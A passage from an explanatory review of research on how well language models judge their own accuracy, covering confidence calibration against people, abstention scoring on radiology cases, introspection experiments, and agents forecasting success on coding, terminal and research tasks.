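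*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports far worse results on a task in which six models matched written answers to the ages of their authors. Of the models with published figures, Claude Fable 5 did best, but its confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right, which explains about 1% of the variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same number every time, averaging 88%. It was easier to tell from a stated percentage which model had given it than whether the answer was correct. One possible reason for the contrast is that an obscure trivia question looks obscure, while nothing in a piece of writing shows that its author's age is hard to guess. Newer models' stated confidence is therefore not reliable on every short task.

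### People and chatbots before and after a test

These error rates are easier to judge next to people's on the same questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and, in two of its five studies, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. People and models forecast American football games and the Oscars, played a drawing game like Pictionary, and answered trivia questions and questions about life at a university.

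In the football study, 502 people and two chatbots picked the winners of each week's games during the 2023–2024 season. They then estimated how many of their picks would be right.

| Forecaster | Picks that were right | Estimated share right | Average weekly error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 |

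ChatGPT's estimates were significantly closer to the truth than people's, while Bard's were not clearly better or worse. But each chatbot did the task only once a week, so ChatGPT's figures come from nine attempts. Across all five studies, the chatbots were, if anything, slightly better calibrated than people, and both groups tended to be overconfident.

People and chatbots differed more clearly after the task, when people lowered their estimates if they had done badly, while ChatGPT and Gemini often did not. In a typical human case that Trent Cash described in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*, someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would afterwards estimate about 16. Gemini expected to recognise 10 of 20 drawings, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated 14. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5, about as many as people did.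 Claude Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other chatbots.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance from the experience of doing a task, such as the effort of trying to recall a name, and that chatbots have no such experience. Yet the experiments on internal probabilities show that models do have information about how difficult a task is. Models may fail to turn that information into an accurate written estimate, especially one about a whole batch of answers.

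Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence and worked with Michael and colleagues, has run another comparison of people and language models. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, both groups guessed how others had answered a survey, as in the game show Family Feud, and then estimated their own and others' scores. The design can separate overestimating one's own score, thinking oneself better than others, and being too certain of an estimate. The platform collects forecasts of results before researchers release them. It closed its forecasting survey for this study on 30 November 2026, and the listing gives no results yet.

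### Choosing not to answer

Besides asking a model for a percentage, researchers can test whether it knows its limits by letting it decline questions and checking whether it declines the right ones. RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), made by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, does this with medical images. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the 2026 results for 200 cases, 16 models and a panel of radiologists.

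Each answer comes with a confidence from 0 to 4. A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A fully confident answer therefore gains points on average only if it is more likely right than wrong, as with the dollar bets that Barkan and colleagues offered. Unlike the all-or-nothing scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this rule penalises wild guesses.

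The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A system that gets 110 cases right and 90 wrong, always at full confidence, would score 1,100 − 900 = 200. If it had said "I don't know" on 60 of the 90 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,100 − 300 = 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, almost a quarter less. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any of the models, nearly as many as the radiologists, but did not have the highest combined score among them. Since accuracy was so close, much of the gap probably comes from misplaced confidence. The research team concluded that several models would have scored much better by declining more often. The models built for medical use had the same problem. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

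The models' diagnostic skill has improved quickly. In September 2025, the best model got about 30% of diagnoses right on the first version of the test. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

Tests that let a model decline to answer can also avoid the effects of a chatbot's habits of speech. In the "Delegate Game" of *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a model sees how good its teammate is, then answers each question or passes it to the teammate to get the most right answers for the team. Eight of 11 models, from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, improved the team's score on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short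 factual questions without answer options. Some models had a useful signal of which questions they would get right but lost the benefit by answering too often or delegating too often.

To remove the effect of such habits, the post also correlates a model's choice to answer with whether it had got the same question right earlier. A model that judged itself perfectly would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0. The best model reached 0.32. This score may overstate self-knowledge, since a model can use clues such as the length of a question.

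### What a model learns when it learns to predict its own accuracy

If models carry a signal about their errors but express it badly, more training might teach them to express it. Kadavath and colleagues' training produces better estimates, but it left open what exactly a model learns. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) examined this in ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking.

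They used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered at once without written reasoning. The answer options make two quantities easy to compute. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency measures how far it concentrates its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

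Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$, $M$ is the number of options, and $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it always picks the same option. An invented question with four options, where B is correct, shows how the two quantities can part:

| Probability on A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Consistency |
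|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

For each model, the researchers trained a copy to predict the original's accuracy on a question before answering it, again through an extra output. They tested the copies on whole topics left out of the training. On these topics, the percentages the models wrote before training had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the extra output had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets written percentages against an internal reading.

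What the copies had learned to predict depended on the subject. On medical questions, the predictions of the copy of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. A possible explanation is that the held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas a held-out medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. To check this, the researchers gave science and medical questions to copies trained on arithmetic, and their predictions switched to following consistency.

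The same pattern held for single questions. The less a test question resembled those in the training data, the further the prediction shifted from the model's accuracy toward its consistency.

Yax and colleagues explain this by what each ability requires. A model can gauge its own consistency on any question because the information is inside it, and copies of the model learned to do this early in training. Predicting accuracy requires graded results on similar questions, much as an outside observer could learn from examples which subjects a student is bad at. The network stores what it learned from those results, so it can predict its accuracy only on the kinds of question they covered.

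Models fail to notice their confident errors because they give them as consistently as confident right answers. If a model's training text repeated a wrong date more often than the right one, the model would give the wrong date nearly every time, as in the last row of the table. Its consistency would be 0.88, the same as in the first row, so a prediction of accuracy based on consistency would be high in both cases. On the medical questions, the copy of Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the original's accuracy was far below that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

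Asking again doesn't help with such errors either. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three further attempts agreed with the original answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried would not have caught those errors. To catch them, someone has to compare the answer with a source outside the model, or with graded answers to very similar questions.

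The study's results may not carry over fully to other systems, because its models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and answered from memory. A larger model that reasons could sometimes catch a firmly stored falsehood by working out the answer another way, though this seems more likely for a calculation than for an isolated date. People may not be much better at judging their own accuracy, since Yax and colleagues point to evidence that people's confidence in what they see also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

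### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

If a model could detect how consistent its own answers are, that would count as introspection. A direct test of introspection is to compare a model's predictions about itself with those of another model that has the same information about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second letter of their reply would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behavior.

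On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, neither was simply the better predictor. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions partly changed too, matching the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, even though that training included no questions about GPT-4o itself.

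Binder and colleagues think that the model may run through its answer internally and then read off the property it is asked about. Asked for the second letter of the word that follows "Near the summits of Mount", it would produce "Fuji" internally and report "u". This would explain why, in the same experiments, the models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their own response, all of which would require running through a long text at once. A model that cannot predict the length of one reply has little introspective basis for predicting how many tokens a whole job will take. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or to a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%).

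*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to comparisons of this kind because models with different training data have different habits. A model might predict itself better simply because its predictions come from the same habits as its behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defends the opposite view with a test designed to separate self-modelling from outside inference. It reports that frontier models, the most capable of their time, have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training. It also found that the ability did not carry over easily between tasks, which limits its use as a general gauge of competence.

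The LessWrong post tests the same ability through a decision task called the Second Chance Game. The model sees a question it answered in an earlier session that it has no memory of. The researchers tell it, sometimes falsely, that its answer was wrong and ask for a different one. To change its answer on purpose, the model has to work out what it said before. As a control, the researchers instead tell it that its answer was lost and ask it to choose again.

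Several models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, which could mean that they anticipated their own answers or that they chose more randomly. When the four models whose probabilities were available changed an answer, they moved to the option they had originally ranked second 44% to 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the other three options. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, unlike GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, also spread their probabilities more widely during the game, as they would if they were adding randomness. The post concludes that models had only limited success at anticipating their own answers.

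### Whether models can report their internal states

Behaviour alone doesn't establish what happens inside a model, so Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered the inner process directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey recorded Claude's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works, for text written in capital letters. Lindsey then subtracted the activations for ordinary text and took the difference as the pattern for "all caps". Finally, Lindsey added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

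When Lindsey injected a concept at the right place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named it about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero in these tests. It also describes work by other researchers in which further training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, so the 20% rate may partly reflect a lack of practice.

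In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as its own. Its account of what it had intended therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail such tests, that the set-up differs from ordinary use, and that models often add details about their inner experience that nobody can verify.

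Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results fall short of introspection in a strong sense. They require that a model's report depend on something the input alone does not reveal, and that the model represent facts about its own states, not just be in them. They first re-examined a test in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so a model could pass the test without access to its internal states.

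Lindsey's injections meet the first condition, since nothing in the input reveals them. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also puts the model in an unusual state, and the model may be reporting only that. They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its activations alone. Four open models often called these trials injections, even when told to distinguish the two. They could not run this experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so it weakens Lindsey's interpretation without testing it directly.

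Singh and colleagues also describe a detector that needs no self-knowledge. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal total passed a limit could be highly accurate without representing anything about itself. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a model monitors its own thoughts, and Lindsey agrees that the evidence on this point is indirect. Such a rule would be enough to forecast a model's success if the internal total rose and fell with the chance of being right. It would not work when the model has firmly stored a falsehood, because the model's internal state contains no sign of the error.

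## Experiments on whether models can predict success at a task

A model could judge its answers to short questions well and still misjudge its chances of completing a whole job, such as repairing a login service, because that takes more than recall. Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments in 2025 on whether models can predict their success at programming tasks, starting with tasks that take a single reply.

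### One attempt at a short program

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, which contains 1,140 small Python programming tasks. Each model stated the probability that it would solve each task in one attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing later would be a very costly mistake. The model wrote the code in a separate session, and tests checked whether it worked. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

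Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most could still rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and also seemed to rank tasks better. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several of them ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

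In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned a dollar if its code passed the tests and lost a dollar if the code failed. The model learned the result immediately, and the full history stayed in its prompt for the next offer.

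Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from two groups of tasks, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can mix solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, and each model went through all of them, so half of all offers were solvable. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

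$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A perfect forecaster accepts every solvable contract and no others, earning 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over nine. A model that accepts every contract or picks at random earns nothing on average.

GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely moved over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end than at the start. These models got only slightly better at ranking the tasks. They earned more because they became choosier, mostly turning down the contracts they had rated least likely to succeed. All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after they had failed half the time.

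To find out whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates, Barkan and colleagues used the economist's standard test. A rational contractor accepts when

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) > u(w)$$

where $p$ is the stated chance of success, $w$ the profit so far and $u(w)$ the value the contractor puts on having it. Someone who values every dollar equally should accept whenever $p$ is above 1/2. Someone who minds losing a dollar twice as much as they enjoy winning one should accept only above 2/3. The models fitted this pattern well. At each level of profit, a model accepted nearly all the contracts it rated above some threshold and declined nearly all those below it. All of them were cautious, as people usually are.

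The models chose sensibly given their estimates, but the estimates were wrong. A model that gives every task an 80% chance expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents per contract, so it accepts them all. If it can do only half of them, it earns nothing overall, and it loses a dollar on each failed contract that a better forecaster would have declined. The models' caution also explains how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could become much choosier when its estimates fell only a little. With an acceptance threshold of 2/3, a drop from 70% to 60% turns an acceptance into a refusal.

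There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, in the same line, so the number may have determined the decision. The thresholds also came from the same decisions they were then used to explain. The experiment used only tasks that all the models solved or all of them failed, leaving out the 676 on which the models differed. A contractor could do well on the remaining tasks by judging how hard each one is for models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities in particular.

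### Estimates after every step

The third experiment used longer tasks, the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, each a single command or edit. After every call, and again after submitting its repair, it estimated its chance of succeeding at the task. The experiment tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting than after the first step. The Sonnet models gained confidence faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which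 at first raised the AUROC. Later, their confidence on the tasks they would fail caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting point. For several Sonnet models, it partly recovered when they reviewed the repair they had submitted.

The first two experiments tested GPT-5.1 and the newer Claude models with hidden reasoning switched off, though these models normally use it. The third experiment left it on for four models, which did about as well as the others or worse. A bigger limitation is that the experiments didn't compare the models with people. Experienced programmers might also be overconfident about these tasks, but paying them to forecast and attempt hundreds of long repairs would have been very expensive. Barkan and colleagues could only cite the trivia and drawing studies by Cash's group, in which models ranked their chances about as well as people did.

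### Forecasts and reviews of larger repairs

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on harder tasks. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines in about four files, and gave them to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It saw only the task and the unrepaired code in one condition, reviewed the finished repair in a second, and reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs in a third. It could read files but not run anything, because running the tests would have given away the answer.

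| Model | Repairs that worked | Estimate before the work | Estimate after review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for working repairs were below 30%.

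Estimates made before the work tended to rank the tasks better than estimates made by reviewing the finished repair, even though a reviewer has more information. The AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one task, an agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Beforehand, the agent put its chance of success at 45%, because it needed the setting's exact internal name and had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer saw tidy code that seemed to cover every case and put the chance at 82%, but the repair failed.

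The evidence for this difference is weak. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, they run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. None of the three differences is individually statistically significant. All three are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if reviews and forecasts were equally good. The three models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so they are not fully independent tests. It is safer to conclude that reading the finished repair did not clearly help, which is still surprising.

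A model might also overrate repairs because they are its own. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's work on 25 tasks. Both models gave higher estimates to the repairs by GPT-5.2-Codex, which did succeed more often on the full set of tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 74% chance of success for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT-5.2-Codex's. They were also overconfident about both sets of repairs.

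### Looking for bugs, and what it changed

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. It also made the review more thorough and raised its cost from 23 to 52 cents per repair. One repair that failed was meant to make a library website return an extra book identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer approved of the neat one-line change and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later step would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

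Lowering estimates doesn't necessarily make them more informative, as with the constant correction to Forecaster A. To tell whether the estimates had become more informative or only lower, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for repairs that worked and for repairs that didn't.

| Model | Average fall, working repairs | Average fall, failed repairs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
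|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell uniformly in the bug-hunting reviews, and its ranking of the repairs did not improve. Applying Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, to its ordinary reviews reduced their calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviews. But the ordinary reviews hardly ranked the repairs at all, so the corrected estimates were probably all close to 35%, which would make them well calibrated but nearly useless, like Forecaster B's. The other two models' estimates fell further on failed repairs, which would make them better at telling failed repairs from successful ones if the result holds up. With so few tasks, neither difference was statistically significant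 (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

Even the best of these estimates did worse than a single fixed number. Claude Opus 4.5's repairs worked 27% of the time, so predicting 27% for every repair would give a Brier score of 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20. The bug-hunting reviews scored 0.26, which is worse. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the fixed prediction would score 0.23 and the reviews scored 0.31. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were 0.17 and 0.51. An engineer with a modest record of past repairs would therefore have made better estimates than any of these agents, although the agents did not have that record.

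Agreement among the three models was not a reliable sign that their predictions were correct. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro expected nearly every repair to succeed, so when the models agreed, they were almost always all predicting success. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and the accuracy of their shared predictions rose to 38%.

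### Doubts partway through a job

A warning halfway through a job would save money if it came mainly on jobs that were going to fail. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent read the record of each repair when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and estimate its chance of success. Confidence fell over time for both successful and failed repairs. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Only Gemini 3 Pro became better at ranking the repairs, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 later on.

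In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. This may be because these agents rated their own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent told to look for signs of confusion, which a half-finished repair always shows. In both experiments, the change in confidence predicted the outcome poorly.

Confidence at the end of a task can be much more useful on other kinds of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open models, the largest being Kimi K2.6, hard questions that need many web searches or expert knowledge. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and their final statements separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

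The reason seems to be that searching agents often change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search it is about to abandon has little bearing on the answer it eventually gives. After the last change of direction, confidence began to track the outcome, ending 15 points above its earlier average in successful runs and 6 points below it in failed ones. In line with this, letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than stopping it partway.

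The research agents were probably better final judges than the code reviewers because they could check their answers. An agent looking for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador can check whether the man it found fits every clue, but a reviewer who isn't allowed to run the tests can't tell whether a repair works.

An agent can fail because the request leaves out a detail, such as which login page has the bug, and a single confidence percentage doesn't identify that problem. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state two numbers at each step: their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about whether the request was complete. Half of the test tasks lacked necessary details, which the agents could ask for. On simulated household chores, averaged over five models including GPT-5.1, the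 two-number version scored 73% higher than a single-confidence version on a combined measure of catching incomplete requests and leaving complete ones alone.

### Three models on the same terminal tasks

Most of these experiments compared models of similar strength, but *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two that are small enough to run on a personal computer, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with extra training in terminal work (setting up systems, fixing code and processing data by typing commands). The experiments used two sets of tasks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks).

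The measurement was more careful than in the earlier studies. Each model gave five estimates per task, from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged them. They then had the model attempt each task up to 32 times, so they could compare its estimate with a measured success rate on that task instead of a single result that could be due to luck. In the table, the average estimate is the success rate plus the reported overestimate.

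| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

The strongest model, GLM-5.2, was the least overconfident, but on TBLite this was mostly because it succeeded more often. The three models' estimates there ranged from 77% to 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. When the tasks became harder, however, all three models lowered their estimates almost as much as their success rates fell.

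One Terminal-Bench task involved checking users' credentials on a live network connection. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the estimates reflected the difference in performance. Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and solved it 29 times.

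On TBLite, the models' estimates again scored worse than a fixed number would have. GLM-5.2's estimates had a Brier score of 0.21, while giving its average success rate for every task would have scored 0.20. The small models' estimates scored 0.30 and 0.40, while a fixed number would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24.

Repeated attempts made the small models much more successful, but the models were not good at judging which attempts had succeeded. At least one of Tmax-9B's 32 attempts succeeded on 84% of the TBLite tasks, but someone still has to pick out a successful one. Suvarna and colleagues had each model choose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. A random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, and those of the small models 54% and 55%.

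### Training agents on what happened

If models are poor forecasters because they lack feedback, training could supply it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and its confidence that the whole task would end in success. It attempted each task six times during training. Each step with confidence $c$ earned a reward based on $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if that attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Like the Brier score, this favors confidence figures that match the actual chance of success.

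The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact form of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Before training, its average confidence was about 48%, although only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. (Failed attempts last longer and so contribute more steps.) After training, its average confidence was 8% to 16%.

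Learning to predict failure is a different achievement, and Hathidara points out that an agent's confidence can rank steps correctly for three reasons: the task may be easy, this particular attempt may be going well, or the attempt may be near its end. The third reason can mislead researchers who score all steps together, because the step number alone predicts failure. An agent still wandering around the kitchen at step 40 will probably fail, and predicting that takes no self-knowledge. In two of three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success in recorded runs about as well as the trained agent's confidence, or better.

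Hathidara therefore scored the first three steps separately and compared attempts in two ways, across different tasks and within the same task. Suppose the agent succeeds at "put a clean mug on the shelf" in four of six attempts and never at "heat an egg and put it in the fridge". If it is more confident on the mug task than on the egg task, it can tell which tasks it is more likely to complete. To show that it can also tell which attempts will succeed, it must be more confident in the four good attempts at the mug task than in the two bad ones. After a few steps, the untrained agent could already distinguish between tasks moderately well. Training improved this somewhat and let the agent do it from the first step, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Before training, the agent had given exactly 50% at that step for every task in a check of 64. Among attempts at the same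 task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable gain.

This fits the limit on forecasts made before a run, since every attempt at a task looks the same at the first step. A gain would have to come from later events, and in ALFWorld the agent did not learn to predict success from them. It learned to do so slightly in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. There, the AUROC among attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full length of the games. The evidence also comes from only one training run per reward, on small models and simple simulated worlds.

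Training on results may not teach a model its weaknesses on unfamiliar work either. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models that handle images and text to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Their predictions were 13 to 16 points too high before training and within 2 points afterwards. But the trained models correctly identified which of two kinds of task was harder for them only 39% to 63% of the time, around chance. As in the experiments by Yax's group on exam questions, feedback on one kind of task did not teach a model where it was weak on another.

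A cheaper alternative is to leave the model unchanged and give it a record of its past attempts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) stored each graded attempt with the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a lesson written after grading. After finishing a new task, the model consulted this record before settling on its confidence. In 23 of 24 comparisons across nine sets of tasks and four models, this method ranked right results above wrong ones at least as well as answering ten times and measuring agreement, at a tenth of the cost. A record with lessons seems to help more than the run of nine contracts without lessons did, though this method judges finished work and the contracts called for forecasts.

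### Whether stronger models are less overconfident

On a fixed set of tasks, overconfidence usually shrinks as models improve, even if they get no better at judging their own abilities. If a model always predicts an 85% chance of success and its success rate rises from 45% to 75%, its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 10. This seems to explain part of the improvement in the terminal results. The Claude models in the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues are better evidence of progress in self-assessment, because their ranking of tasks seemed to improve as well. *ConfidenceBench* also found that larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration on its 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of 15 models beat the one person who took the test. Newer models were not always better calibrated, however, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident.

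The strongest evidence that the problem persists comes from harder tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, August 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. The researchers asked it to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving. It gave a probability for each and then tried them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

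| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, a remarkable result, and its estimates helped predict which ones it would solve (AUROC 0.71). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-rated problems. But the probabilities themselves were far off. The model often mistook a promising first reduction of a problem for most of a proof.

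The design probably exaggerated the error. The model picked its own problems, and picking the most promising items from a long list tends to select those that were overrated, even if the estimates are right on average across the list. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them from closely related problems.

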